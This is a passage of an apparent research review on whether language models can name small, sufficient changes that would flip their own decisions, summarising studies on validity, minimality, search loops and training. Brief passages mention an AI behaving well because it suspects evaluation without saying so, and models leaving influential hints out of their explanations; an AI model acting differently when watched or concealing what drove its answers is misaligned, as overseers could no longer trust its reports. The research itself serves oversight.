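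They propose that the lender share the work by training several equally good models at its next update and deploying one under which the change it advised still works. If a change has a probability p of working on a randomly chosen model, the probability that it works on at least one of k independently chosen models is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A change with a 50% chance of working on one model would therefore have an 87.5% chance of working on at least one of three. The applicant in the margin model would have to aim about £4,600 higher to get the same chance by herself. The method helps much less when a change is unlikely to work, since ten models raise a 1% chance to only about 10%.

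This calculation covers one person, but the lender uses the same model for everyone, and a model that keeps one applicant's advice valid may invalidate another's. Ganesh and colleagues chose the model that kept the most advice valid, which preserved more of it, but not always all of it. The lender's promise also applies only to its own decisions. Advice with a wide safety margin is more likely to meet other lenders' requirements too.

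### Is the nearest change a trick?

Searching for a nearby input that flips a decision also produces adversarial examples, which are inputs that someone has altered, often imperceptibly, so that a model gets them wrong. One is a 3D-printed turtle that an image classifier labels as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues point out that DeepFool, a standard attack, searches for the smallest change that alters the classification, so its output is a counterfactual.

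Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of method in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*. For a linear score, Wachter and colleagues' method and DeepFool both move straight towards the boundary, and their results get closer as the penalty for missing it rises. Pawelczyk and colleagues also used census and bail data to rank features by how much each method changed them. The rankings were most alike for methods of the same type, with correlations between 0.90 and 1.00, where 1 means identical rankings.

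Researchers disagree about what separates counterfactual explanations from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, consider them formally equivalent and say the difference is whether the change means something to a person, as a change in income does and a change in thousands of pixel values does not. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, replies that only adversarial examples must be misclassified. A perfect image classifier would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, such as the nearest image of a 9 to a given image of a 3. He adds that an adversarial example need not be the nearest input that changes the decision, because an attack can also succeed with a more distant one.

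Freiesleben's distinction is more convincing, and it helps explain why very small changes can be unreliable. Training data cover only a tiny part of the space of possible images, so many inputs close to any image are unlike anything the model has learned from. The nearest input that flips the decision is therefore likely to be one the model gets wrong. The change is valid for that model, but another model trained on the same data may not make the same mistake. Freiesleben notes that adversarial examples further from the boundary tend to work on more models, so attackers face a similar trade-off between distance and reliability.

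Errors of this kind can also occur in lending. In one of Freiesleben's examples, an applicant gets a loan by claiming two more pets than she has. The explanation "With two more pets, you would have been approved" could be both valid and minimal, and an auditor would want to know about it. But it would be poor advice to a borrower, because it would stop working as soon as the lender fixed the model.

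## Can language models name a change that is both small and sufficient?

When a clinician asks a language model which change would have altered its rating, the model normally proposes one without testing it. This is much like the adviser guessing where the lender's boundary lies, except that the boundary is the model's own. Researchers first measured whether the proposed changes actually flip the model's decision, and only later whether they are larger than necessary.

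### Early tests of validity

Madsen and colleagues asked five models to edit a text as little as possible so that the answer to a question about it would change. The models were Mistral 7B (7B means 7 billion parameters, or adjustable weights) and two sizes each of Llama 2 and Falcon. Llama 2 and Mistral consistently passed the re-test only when judging whether a film review was positive or negative. They were unreliable on multiple-choice questions about short stories and on deciding whether one passage follows from another. Falcon did poorly on every task.

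These results cover only texts that the model had already classified correctly. Without that restriction, a model could pass the test without changing the text. For example, if it misclassified a positive review as negative and researchers then asked for a negative version, it could return the same review, classify it as negative again, and appear to have succeeded.

Dehghanighobadi and colleagues tested seven models on six datasets, including school mathematics problems. In one problem, a man fills a box with sweets until it weighs 2 pounds, triples the weight, adds 2 pounds and then doubles the result, which gives 16 pounds. Llama 3.1 70B solved this correctly. The researchers then asked it to revise the problem so that its answer would be 25. It changed the starting weight to 3 pounds, which makes the correct answer 22, and when re-tested on the revised problem it answered 26. A starting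 weight of 3.5 pounds would have made the correct answer 25.

Most of the models produced valid changes to these problems less than 10% of the time. One model's rate rose from 0% to 86% when the re-test included the earlier conversation, probably because the model could repeat the number the researchers had asked for.

*Mind the Gap* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2025) examined how models of 1 to 70 billion parameters explained their decisions on three classification tasks. The models' counterfactuals often seemed reasonable to people but did not always change the decision. Randl and colleagues solved this by having the model write many varied candidates and re-testing each one. The final answer is valid because it has been tested, so the model doesn't need to predict which changes would flip its decision.

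### Measuring minimality on a complete list

To measure minimality, Mayne and colleagues used three tasks small enough that every possible input could be listed. The first was the income task described earlier, which has 1,920 possible people. In the second, the model predicts whether a house costs more than $1,500,000 from its floor area and its numbers of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors, with 1,600 possible combinations. In the third, it predicts heart disease from age, sex, blood pressure and cholesterol, with 1,936 combinations.

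Once the researchers had the model's decision on every combination, they asked the model to revise each case so that its decision would be different. They checked whether the revised case was valid by looking up the decision they had already collected for it. They found the smallest valid change by comparing the original with every case that had received the other decision. This works even if the model's predictions about real incomes or house prices are wrong, because the question is only where the model's own answers switch.

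Each model received an open request for any revision that would change its decision and a minimal request for the smallest such revision. The minimal request also included instructions for calculating Gower's distance and specified that the revision should fall just across the model's decision boundary. In the paper's illustration, a model predicts that a 65-year-old who left school after sixth grade earns less than $50,000. It answers the open request with a 35-year-old who has a bachelor's degree. For the minimal request, it lowers the age to 55 and keeps the sixth-grade education, but this doesn't change its prediction.

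The seven models were Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, two versions of DeepSeek-R1, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1 and o3. Their average results were as follows:

| Task | Request | Valid | Average excess distance of valid answers | Exactly minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | Open | 97.1% | 0.127 | 8.5% |
| Income | Minimal | 36.3% | 0.019 | 18.1% |
| House prices | Open | 95.6% | 0.363 | under 0.1% |
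| House prices | Minimal | 19.6% | 0.026 | 12.4% |
| Heart disease | Open | 97.9% | 0.357 | 0.1% |
| Heart disease | Minimal | 27.1% | 0.021 | 14.4% |

When the models were asked for any change that would flip the decision, they nearly always named one that worked, but it was much larger than necessary. Most of their proposals failed when they were asked to change as little as possible. Across all three tasks, they named a minimal change in 2.9% of cases when asked for any change and 14.9% when asked for a minimal one. No model reached 32% on any task.

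### High scores without self-knowledge

A model can achieve high validity under the open request without knowing where its decision boundary is. OpenAI's o3 proposed valid changes every time, but with an average excess distance of 0.16 on income, 0.42 on house prices and 0.50 on heart disease. On the income task, 0.16 is equivalent to about 26 unnecessary years of age. When o3 had to raise a house's predicted price above $1,500,000, 46% of the time it proposed the largest house in the dataset, which has 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and four floors. If a model's predictions never fall as a house gets bigger, the largest house gets the higher rating whenever any house does, so proposing it is a safe way to be valid.

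In the heart disease dataset, o3 chose the highest or lowest point for 34% of its answers. Mayne and colleagues did not find this pattern for income, perhaps because people don't simply earn more as they get older. The models' answers there tended to fall in particular regions of the data. To raise a predicted income, Llama 3.3 70B often proposed someone aged between 30 and 50 with a bachelor's degree. This describes a typical high earner, and it would be much the same whoever the question was about.

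The small excess distances under the minimal request don't show self-knowledge either. A model could respond to every expensive house by proposing to remove 500 square feet, the smallest step in the dataset (a distance of 0.013). That change would flip the decision only for houses right beside the boundary, and for those it is exactly minimal. The model's valid answers would have zero excess distance, even though its rule ignores the boundary. The real models' results were similar, in that most of their answers to the minimal request were invalid, but between half and two-thirds of the valid ones were exactly minimal.

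Random error alone would not produce so many failures. In the margin model from the previous section, an adviser with unbiased estimates and no safety margin is right half the time. The language models averaged 20% to 36%, which suggests that their proposals tended to fall short of the boundary.

The trade-off was worse on some tasks than on others. On income, the 70-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 gave valid answers to 92.5% of open requests, with an average excess of 0.06, equivalent to about ten years of age, and 19.7% of its answers were exactly minimal. Asking it for the smallest change reduced even the share of exactly minimal answers, to 4.2%. No model did nearly as well on the other tasks, which have four features compared with two for income.

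### Why the small changes fell short

Several checks suggest that the trade-off doesn't depend on details of the experiment. Mayne and colleagues asked Llama 3.3 70B for small changes under three other measures of distance, including one that used a separate language model to score how similar two descriptions were in meaning. Under every measure, validity fell from 100% to between 12% and 15%. They describe this as a test on house prices, but the test may have used the income data, because the figures for Gower's distance are identical to Llama's income results.

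They also had o3 write 20 versions of each request, and none led Llama to give answers that were both valid and minimal. They repeated the main experiment with all the models at a temperature of 1, a setting that makes word choice more random. Average validity on income under the minimal request was 34%, close to the original 36%.

Mayne and colleagues considered three possible reasons for the failures. One is that slight rewording may move a model's decision boundary, so that a proposal fails one re-test and passes the next. They tested this by asking Llama the income question in 50 wordings. Its decisions varied with the wording only in a narrow band around the boundary, and 91.4% of the proposals that had originally failed also failed under all 50 wordings. An unstable boundary therefore explains few of the failures for this model and task.

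Another possible reason is that the models can't calculate the distances. Mayne and colleagues gave each model a house and four alternatives and asked which alternative was closest. The reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer, were right 98% to 100% of the time, and the others 58% to 72%. Difficulty with distance may therefore have held some models back. But o3 was right every time, and only 40% of its small changes were valid on house prices. The DeepSeek models compared distances almost perfectly but had the lowest validity of all on income, at about 10%.

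The remaining explanation is that the models don't predict their own decisions. A model could find the smallest valid change by predicting what it would decide if given the changed case, then adjusting the change accordingly. Mayne and colleagues read 30 randomly chosen reasoning traces that DeepSeek-R1 70B wrote before answering the house-price questions, and found no explicit attempt to do this. Instead, the model relied on general claims, such as that more bathrooms usually mean a higher price, and often treated the decision as the work of an outside system it couldn't inspect.

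If the model simply hadn't thought of predicting its own decisions, instructions should have helped. Mayne and colleagues gave it a plan with six steps:

1. Propose a revised case.
2. Imagine seeing that case in a new conversation, and predict the decision.
3. Check whether the predicted decision differs from the original.
4. If it does, move the case closer to the original. If it doesn't, move it further away.
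5. Repeat this for at least five different cases.
6. Choose the nearest case that is predicted to work.

This resembles the adviser's search with queries, except that the model's predictions replace the real decisions. If those predictions are wrong, the search goes wrong too. On house prices, validity rose only from 21.4% to 23.3%, and average excess distance rose from 0.025 to 0.033.

One of the published traces shows how the plan can go wrong. The task was to bring the predicted price of a house below $1,500,000. The house had 10,000 square feet, five bedrooms, four bathrooms and three floors. The model calculated the distance for reducing each feature by one step, found that removing 500 square feet was the smallest change, and predicted that this would probably be enough. It did not predict its decision for any of the other three changes or for a larger reduction in area.

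This evidence makes poor self-prediction the leading explanation but doesn't prove it. Mayne and colleagues reviewed one model's traces on one task, and a trace may not show everything that affects the answer. They noticed that the model's predictions were often wrong but did not measure how often. The instructions may also have contributed. Much of the minimal request concerns distance, so a model might treat smallness as the main goal and then justify the smallest step as sufficient. The published trace fits that explanation too. Measuring the accuracy of self-predictions before asking for any counterfactual would help distinguish the two explanations.

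### Whether models should have a self-model

Mayne and colleagues suggest that poor self-prediction would be unsurprising, because training does little to encourage a self-model, or representation of the model's own behavior. Initial training rewards predicting text, most of which is about the outside world. Later training rewards good answers but doesn't normally reward correct predictions of what the model would say in a separate conversation. Mayne and colleagues think new training objectives are probably needed.

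The argument is weaker for models that learn to carry out long tasks. A model choosing between two ways to prove a theorem may do better if it can judge which one it can complete, so training on such tasks could reward some self-knowledge as a by-product. But judging that it is good at algebra is different from identifying the age at which its income prediction switches, and success on long tasks rarely depends on anything like the second ability.

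A model that could say which blood pressure would change its rating would help the people who check its decisions. Some people nevertheless find the missing self-model reassuring, because they would rather AI systems did not become self-aware. In AI safety, that worry usually concerns a model's awareness of its own situation, such as whether it is being tested or is in real use. This awareness is much broader than the ability to say what would change a rating, but training for that ability could strengthen it. Researchers could check by measuring awareness of testing before and after such training. Until they do, greater awareness remains a possible drawback of the training, but incorrect explanations are still misleading to clinicians.

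### Small edits to free text

When inputs are ordinary text, they cannot all be listed, so researchers instead measure closeness, or how much of the original text an edit preserves. A common measure is edit distance, the number of insertions, deletions and replacements needed to turn one text into the other, usually divided by the length of the longer text.

An edit can be close to the original without being the smallest one that flips the decision. One that preserves 95% of a review is close, but a different edit might have flipped the decision while preserving 99%. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) use "minimality" to mean closeness to the original, and they say they don't claim to have found the smallest possible edits.

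Edit distance can also rank changes very differently from a measure based on the facts. In a sentence that gives a person's age, changing 30 to 90 replaces one character and changing 39 to 40 replaces two, so the one-year change is larger by edit distance. By Gower's distance on the income data, the 60-year change is 0.380 and the one-year change is 0.006.

An edit can be a small change to a text but a very large change to the person it describes, which helps to reconcile two results that seem to conflict. Mayne and colleagues found that models change far too much when not asked to limit their changes. Dehghanighobadi and colleagues found in preliminary tests that many models' changes were already fairly small without such a request. Their main tests included predicting income from written descriptions of people, where Llama 3.3 70B's valid edits had an average edit distance of only 9%. But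 changing a few words can turn a cleaner with a high-school diploma into a surgeon with a doctorate while leaving most of the description the same.

The same income results hint at a trade-off between small edits and valid ones in free text. Among three models of similar generations, Mistral 24B had the smallest valid edits, at 5%, but only 53% of its proposals were valid. Llama 3.3 70B's valid edits averaged 9%, with 67% of proposals valid, and Gemma 2 27B's averaged 14%, with 100% valid. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, especially since a smaller Mistral model made edits of 32% and only 68% of its proposals were valid.

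### Larger models flip more of their decisions

Kalyvas and colleagues studied the effect of model size by testing ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, ranging from 1 billion to more than 70 billion parameters. The models did two tasks: classifying film reviews as positive or negative, and identifying the logical relation between two sentences, such as whether one follows from the other. Each model classified a text, edited it to get a different answer, and classified the edited version.

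Larger models did much better. The correlation between size and flip rate was 0.87, where 1 would be a perfect relationship. After allowing for the task, the model family and the wording of the request, each doubling of size was associated with a flip rate about 12 percentage points higher. Going from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters takes about six doublings, which would add over 70 points. A flip rate can't exceed 100%, so the trend must level off as models get larger.

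The texts also stayed close to the originals, and closeness correlated only weakly with model size, at 0.32. In these tests, larger models flipped more decisions without making larger edits. But on the tables of house and patient data, Mayne and colleagues found no clear relationship between a model's general ability and its success. For example, Gemma 2 27B gave more valid answers to the minimal request than the larger Llama 3.3 70B on all three tasks.

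Part of the difference comes from the models tested. Kalyvas and colleagues compared models of different sizes within the same family, including some with very few parameters. The smallest model in Mayne and colleagues' study had 27 billion parameters, and most of their comparisons were between families. A model with 1 billion parameters may fail simply because it can't follow the instructions or write a coherent edit, and making the model larger would fix that problem first.

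Dehghanighobadi and colleagues report figures that mostly show larger models giving valid answers more often, even though they write that smaller models tended to do so. That claim would contradict Kalyvas and colleagues. On decisions about matters such as loans and medical treatment, 33% of the proposals from Llama 3.1 8B were valid, against 90% from Llama 3.3 70B. On income, the figures were 6% and 67%. The smaller Mistral model, however, did better than the larger one, with 86% against 84% on the decisions and 68% against 53% on income.

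The tasks probably matter even more. Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" in a film review changes very few characters but moves the meaning from one extreme to the other, so a small edit to a text can still cross the decision boundary by a wide margin. Taking 500 square feet off a house, by contrast, barely changes it in any sense.

Editing film reviews also requires less knowledge of the particular model. Nearly everyone agrees that "dreadful" is negative, so a model that understands reviews can edit them without predicting anything specific to its own behavior. But it can't tell from general knowledge whether its income prediction switches at 38 or at 41. Kalyvas and colleagues conclude that larger models are better at locating the evidence behind their own predictions. Their results are equally consistent with larger models being better at judging sentiment and logic, both when they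 classify a text and when they edit it.

Kalyvas and colleagues also measured whether the edits matched human judgement. Their datasets mark the passages that people consider relevant to the right answer, and their score is the share of a model's edits that fall within those passages. A model that changes four words, three of them in marked passages, scores 0.75. The score also rose with model size, with a correlation of 0.78. A match with human judgement is evidence about the model's own decisions only to the extent that the model decides as people do.

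The results also depended on how the researchers asked for the edit. When the model first named the words that had led to its decision and then changed only those, its edits were smaller and closer to human judgement, but they flipped the decision less often. Kalyvas and colleagues take this as a sign that such explanations reflect the structure of the request more than the basis of the decision. Smaller edits may also just be less likely to flip a decision. Comparing edits of equal size from the two kinds of request would show which interpretation is right. Either way, someone who judged these explanations by how sensible they looked would prefer the ones that were less often valid.

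In another version, the model could see its original answer while it wrote the edit. This version gave the best flip rate in 12 of 20 combinations of model and task. It avoids the problem that Dehghanighobadi and colleagues identified, because that problem arises when the earlier conversation is still present during the re-test.

The models in these studies are now well behind the strongest ones. The newest models that Mayne and colleagues tested, o3 and GPT-4.1, date from April 2025. Kalyvas and colleagues published their study in September 2026, but the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models they tested are older than o3. Models have since become far better at mathematics and long tasks, which may have improved their counterfactuals. We can't firmly predict by how much from the earlier results, because larger models did considerably better on film reviews, while more capable models were not clearly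 better on house prices.

### Changing a patient's diagnosis

Medical exam questions combine features of both kinds of task because they are written in ordinary language, but the answer can depend on a single number. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Deb Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi (2026) gave six models 150 multiple-choice questions in the style of the American medical licensing exam. After a model answered, the researchers picked one of the other options as a target. The model had to make the smallest realistic change to the case that would make the target correct, and then answer the revised question.

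One question was about the loading dose of heparin, a drug that prevents blood clots, for a man weighing 50 kg. The correct dose is 60 ml per kg × 50 kg × 0.5 units per ml = 1,500 units. MedGemma 27B, a model designed for medicine, had to edit the question so that the answer became 3,000 units. It doubled the man's weight to 100 kg, which gives exactly that dose. Another question was about the most specific biopsy finding for a 24-year-old man with inflamed patches in his bowel, and GPT-4o mini had to edit the case so that the answer changed. It changed the patient's sex but left the symptoms and test results alone, and the answer stayed the same.

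Only 228 of the 900 attempts, or 25.3%, counted as valid. The 672 failures were of four kinds:

| Type of failure | Number | Share of failures |
|---|---|---|
| The answer did not change | 385 | 57.3% |
| The answer changed, but the edit was too large | 175 | 26.0% |
| The edit restated the target answer instead of changing the facts | 104 | 15.5% |
| The program could not read the output | 8 | 1.2% |

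The 25.3% counts only edits that were small and plausible as well as successful, so it differs from the flip rates in the other studies. Adding the 175 edits that changed the answer but were too large brings the share that flipped to about 45%. That is higher than the average for Mayne and colleagues' minimal request on any of their tasks, but the two figures measure different things. In a task with two possible decisions, any change of decision is a success. Here the model had to reach one particular option out of several, which was the first one that differed from the original answer. For some questions, there may have been no small and realistic change that would make that option correct.

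High accuracy on the original questions did not guarantee valid changes. DeepSeek-R1 32B answered 81.6% of the questions correctly but produced valid changes in only 10% of its attempts. MedGemma did best on both measures, with 87.1% accuracy and 63.3% validity. Two models newer than o3, GLM-4.7 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, had validity rates of 10.7% and 25.3%. Validity had almost no relationship with the difficulty of the question.

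No clinician checked the individual scores, which makes them less certain. GPT-4o mini judged the plausibility of 837 of the 900 changes and MedGemma judged the other 63, but both were also among the models being tested. A model that favours its own way of writing could raise its own score. Such bias would affect the comparison between models more than the main finding, since 385 attempts failed simply because the answer did not change.

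Unstable answers could also affect that simpler test. In a separate part of the study, Deb Purkayastha and colleagues added a sentence stating a patient's age, race and sex to each question and changed nothing else. The models' answers changed in 20.3% of 5,400 comparisons. Some added sentences contradicted the case (one described a 25-year-old woman as a 45-year-old man), so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of race or sex. Still, these answers seem less stable than Llama's income predictions, and some edits may have changed the answer by chance.

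## Can search or training give models both?

The language models in the previous section proposed changes without testing them. One remedy is to let the explainer test changes on the deciding model instead of predicting their effects. The other is to train the model to answer more accurately without testing. Testing works well when the deciding model can be re-run. Training has had more mixed results, but it may be the only remedy for decisions that nobody can re-run.

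### Trying changes until one works

Suppose a language model rates the 60-year-old man as high risk at a blood pressure of 135 and would switch to low risk at 125. A search for the smallest change in his blood pressure could go like this:

1. Propose a change. The explainer suggests 130.
2. Re-test it. The deciding model reads the changed record in a fresh context and still rates the man as high risk.
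3. Feed the result back. The explainer learns that 130 failed and suggests 110, which gets a low-risk rating.
4. Shrink the change. The explainer moves back towards 135 and keeps the nearest value that works. It finds that 120 and 125 work and 126 doesn't, so it answers 125.

The explainer has a valid answer after step 3, but without step 4 it would give the clinician 110, which is 15 points lower than necessary.

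Two programs from 2021 were forerunners of this approach for text. MiCE trained an editor to fill in masked words and searched for the smallest share of the text it had to mask to flip a classifier's decision. Polyjuice generated varied rewrites for people to test.

*Iterative Feedback-driven Counterfactual Example Refinement* (Wang, Wang and Feldhus, 2026) describes iFlip, a loop in which a large language model edits a text to change the output of BERT, a much smaller classifier. After each failed edit, the language model gets feedback, which can be BERT's confidence, a list of the words that most influenced BERT, or the language model's own written critique of the edit. The loop stops at the first edit that changes BERT's output.

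These results compare Llama 3.3 70B when it gets written critiques with the same model when it is asked once for a minimal edit. Similarity measures how close the original and edited texts are in meaning, based on a separate model's representations of them, and is 1 if they are identical.

| Text edited | One request: flip rate | Similarity | iFlip: flip rate | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 92% | 0.87 | 99.6% | 0.90 |
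| News articles | 42% | 0.71 | 90% | 0.53 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the first | 40% | 0.90 | 57% | 0.82 |
| Sentence pairs, editing the second | 53% | 0.93 | 68% | 0.86 |

On film reviews, iFlip improved both flip rate and similarity to the original text. On the other tasks, it flipped more decisions but changed the text more. Across all the models and tasks, its flip rates were on average 78.8% higher, in relative terms, than those of three earlier methods, and its similarity scores were 4.95% lower.

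Most of the gain seems to come from repeated testing rather than the content of the feedback. When OLMo 2 7B edited news articles, a single request flipped 31% of decisions. The loop flipped 74% without feedback, 80% with a list of influential words and 79% with a list of random words. Repetition alone could produce a gain of this size, since four independent attempts, each with a 31% chance of working, would succeed at least once 77% of the time.

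iFlip has no shrinking step, so its edits are valid but a smaller one might also have worked. Wang and colleagues tried letting the loop continue after a success, and the flip rate fell because later revisions sometimes undid a working edit. That is a reason to save the working edit before trying a smaller one, rather than a reason not to shrink.

### Searching on a fixed budget

Each attempt costs money and time, so it matters how a search spends its attempts. Tabei allowed a language model 30 calls to find as many ways as possible to reverse a classifier's decision about a person, using data on loans, credit and income. On each call the model proposes five changes. A program discards any that break rules, such as altering a fixed feature, and the classifier tests the rest. The results form a tree, in which each tested record can be the starting point for further changes. To decide where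 to continue, the program follows the branch with the highest value of

average reward + √2 × √(log N / n)

where n is the number of visits to that branch and N is the number of visits to the point it grew from. The reward is higher for changes that the classifier approves, that are small and that differ from earlier successes. The second term grows when a branch has had few visits, so the search doesn't keep returning to the first thing that worked.

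Over 400 cases, this search found an average of 75.2 distinct valid changes per person, compared with 21.0 for DiCE, the older method that searches for several different changes together. But the language model's changes altered 4.2 features on average, about twice as many as DiCE's. Limiting each proposal to one feature reduced that average to 2.8, but also reduced the number of valid changes to 52.5.

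DiCE could query the classifier 10,000 times and took about one second per person. The tree search needed only 127 queries but took almost four minutes, most likely because of the calls to the language model. The tree search therefore suits cases where queries to the classifier are scarce or expensive. Someone who wants one small change and can query the classifier freely has little reason to use it.

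### Whether a tested answer is still a self-explanation

In both studies, a language model explains a separate classifier, so the results are not self-explanations. Randl and colleagues had models run the loop on their own decisions instead. The answer is then about the model itself, but an outside program with the same access could also have found it.

The clinician wants to know which blood pressure would have changed the rating. A tested answer is more reliable than an untested one, so she has no reason to mind who wrote it.

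The difference matters when nobody can run the test. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an AI that may have behaved well because it suspected it was being evaluated, but didn't write this down. There may be no edit to the prompt that removes the suspicion and leaves everything else the same. Re-running a decision can also be impractical if an AI reached it after many hours of work. In such cases an overseer would like to ask the model and trust its answer, which requires a model that can predict its own behavior.

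### Training on edits that worked

Developers can also search in advance and train the model on the results, so that its first answer is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this in *MACRO* with four models of 4 to 12 billion parameters in seven languages. Each model classified sentences by topic and wrote the edits meant to flip its own decisions.

For each sentence, the model writes several edits and a program scores them. The flip score is 1 if the edit produces the requested decision and 0 otherwise. The margin score rewards a successful edit for crossing the decision boundary clearly, and an unsuccessful one for lowering the model's confidence in its original decision. The edit score is

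1 − (edit distance / length of the original)

so an edit a fifth as long as the text scores 0.8. The program adds up the scores, with weights, and pairs the best edit with the worst. Training then makes the model more likely to write the better edit of each pair and less likely to write the worse one.

This raised the flip rate by 12.55% and similarity by 3.13%, in relative terms, compared with asking the untrained model to work step by step. Averaged over the eight combinations of model and task, similarity rose from 0.65 to 0.67 and the flip rate from about 63% to 69%, so nearly a third of the edits still failed.

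Wang and colleagues' training method improved both average validity and average minimality, which shows that the untrained models were not making the best trade-off available to them. Wang and colleagues conclude that the method largely mitigates the trade-off, but it did not eliminate it. With Qwen3 8B, removing the edit score from training raised validity in every language and made the edits much larger. Removing the flip score made the edits smaller and lowered validity by about 12 percentage points. The balance between validity and minimality still depends on the weights given to the scores.

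Fixing the size of the edit is a stricter way to keep a model from making larger edits to achieve validity. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, allowed only one word to change. To create training examples, they hid each word of a text in turn and found the one whose absence most reduced the model's confidence in its decision. They then had the model replace that word with one that would favour its second most likely answer.

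After training on such examples, a model with 13 billion parameters flipped 59.5% of its decisions about the sentiment of tweets, up from 30.3%. The rate rose from 4.9% to 41.7% on news topics but fell from 24.3% to 19.2% on the relation between two sentences. Training on the correct answers to the sentiment task didn't help, since that model flipped only 27.0% of its decisions.

These figures exclude edits that broke the one-word rule. Every remaining edit that flipped the decision was minimal by number of words changed, because only the unchanged text is closer to the original. The same edit could still be very large by a measure based on meaning.

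### Training a model to predict the effect of a change

Models predicted their own decisions poorly, and instructions alone barely helped. Training might help more, but it requires many examples of changes with known effects.

Karvonen and colleagues built CHIVE, a system that produces such examples from ordinary chatbot conversations. It samples 30 responses to each prompt, and an investigating model (usually Claude Opus 4.6) looks for unexpected behavior that occurs fairly often. The investigator then edits the prompt in ways that might remove the behavior and collects 30 new responses to each edited version.

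In one case, a user asked Gemma 3 27B to explain code containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function multiplies a random fraction by the first number, rounds down and adds the second, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a value from 2 to 11. Gemma described the range incorrectly in 26 of 30 responses, apparently because it relied on the names "max" and "min". When the investigator renamed them "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30 responses. Removing the surrounding code made no real difference.

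Karvonen and colleagues turn each experiment into a claim that a particular edit would change how often the behavior occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They label the claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and they discard experiments that fall in between. This gap makes mislabeling by chance less likely. With 30 responses to each prompt, the difference between two measured rates has a standard error of up to 13 points, so an edit with a real effect of 30 points could easily appear to have an effect of 20 or 40.

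### Reading a model's internal activity did not help

Before training any models, Karvonen and colleagues used the claims to test three tools that read a model's activations, the numbers it calculates internally as it processes text. An activation oracle is a model that answers questions about these numbers. A natural-language autoencoder describes them in words. A sparse autoencoder breaks them into features, each with a short label.

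Claude Opus 4.8 read a conversation with Gemma and estimated the probability that a claim about it was true. Without tools, it gave a true claim a higher probability than a false one 81.4% of the time. With the tools, the figures were 81.0%, 80.8% and 81.2%. GPT-5.5 did no better with the tools either, and Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 79.3% to 65.4% with the natural-language autoencoder.

The tools' outputs usually mentioned both what the edit would change and the behavior in question, but hardly ever connected them. The natural-language autoencoder stated the connection for only three of 479 claims where the edit did change the behavior. This test excludes tools that alter the model's activations, since altering them would come close to running the experiment. It therefore shows only that reading activations with these tools added nothing beyond reading the conversation.

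### Prediction improved, but explanations did not

Training did help. Karvonen and colleagues trained two models to answer yes or no to claims about their own conversations, using about 37,000 claims for Qwen3 8B and 40,000 for Qwen3.5 397B. On claims from new investigations, both became about as accurate as Opus 4.8 reading the same conversation. The larger model had also carried out its own investigations, so its improvement could not have come from learning from a more capable investigator.

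The researchers then tested the model on a kind of question that was not in the training data. They added a hint to a prompt, such as the user's opinion or a professor's supposed answer, and asked the model whether it would have answered differently without the hint. The hint had changed the model's answer in half the cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Model and type of hint | Before training | After training | Opus 4.8 |
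|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, opinion on a moral dispute | 50% | 86.5% | 77.5% |
| Qwen3 8B, hint in an exam question | 50% | 65% | 82.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, opinion on a moral dispute | 50% | 55.5% | 64.5% |
| Qwen3.5 397B, hint in an exam question | 59% | 72% | 79.5% |

Before training, the smaller model answered yes almost every time and the larger one usually answered no. Part of the smaller model's gain may therefore come from learning that both answers are common. That can't be the whole explanation, because a model that mixed the two answers at random would score only 50%.

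To give a counterfactual explanation, a model has to name the change, not just answer yes or no. Karvonen and colleagues also trained models to explain their behavior in full, including the edits that would test the explanation. Other models then read these explanations and predicted whether particular edits would change the behavior. The explanations helped weaker readers, but stronger readers were more accurate with the conversation alone. The trained models' counterfactuals were confident and specific but often wrong.

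So a model can learn to judge changes that someone else proposes without learning to propose good ones. It could still help in a search by rejecting candidates that it predicts will fail. But finding the smallest valid change depends on judging candidates close to the decision boundary, and the training data contain few of these because the researchers discarded edits that moved a behavior's rate by between 15 and 50 points.

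### Detecting an influence and admitting it

A model may be able to tell that something affected its decision and still leave it out of its explanation. Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, separated these two abilities in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. They inserted either a single word or a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A" into a question and checked whether the decision changed. For example, a model might say that Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report "to be helpful", but change its answer to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. Its explanation of the second answer should mention "secretly".

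The measure is the correlation between whether the insertion changed the decision and whether the model mentioned the insertion. If a model always mentions insertions, or never does, the correlation is zero. If insertions changed the decision in 50 of 100 cases, and the model mentions 40 of those 50 and 10 of the other 50, the correlation is 0.6.

Cheah and colleagues first used supervised training, giving each model correct yes-or-no answers about whether an insertion had changed its decision. For single-word insertions, the correlation between the model's answers and the truth rose from about zero to 0.537 for Llama and from 0.110 to 0.552 for Qwen. But when asked to explain their decisions, the trained models often wrote that the word had made no difference.

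Reinforcement learning worked better for explanations. The model wrote an explanation and received a reward if it mentioned an insertion that had mattered or left out one that hadn't. With single words, the correlation between influence and mention reached 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. With hints, it reached 0.664 for Llama and 0.607 for Qwen. The paper gives the same two hint scores for detection under supervised training, which may be a copying error, so the single-word results are more reliable evidence.

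Rewards of this kind encourage shortcuts, and Cheah and colleagues checked for several. They used equal numbers of influential and uninfluential insertions, so that a model would gain nothing by always mentioning them. They found no significant increase in explanations that copied large parts of the question to be sure of including the insertion. Explanations did become shorter, especially when the model treated the insertion as unimportant. Shorter explanations are less likely to include a false mention, but they also give the reader less information.

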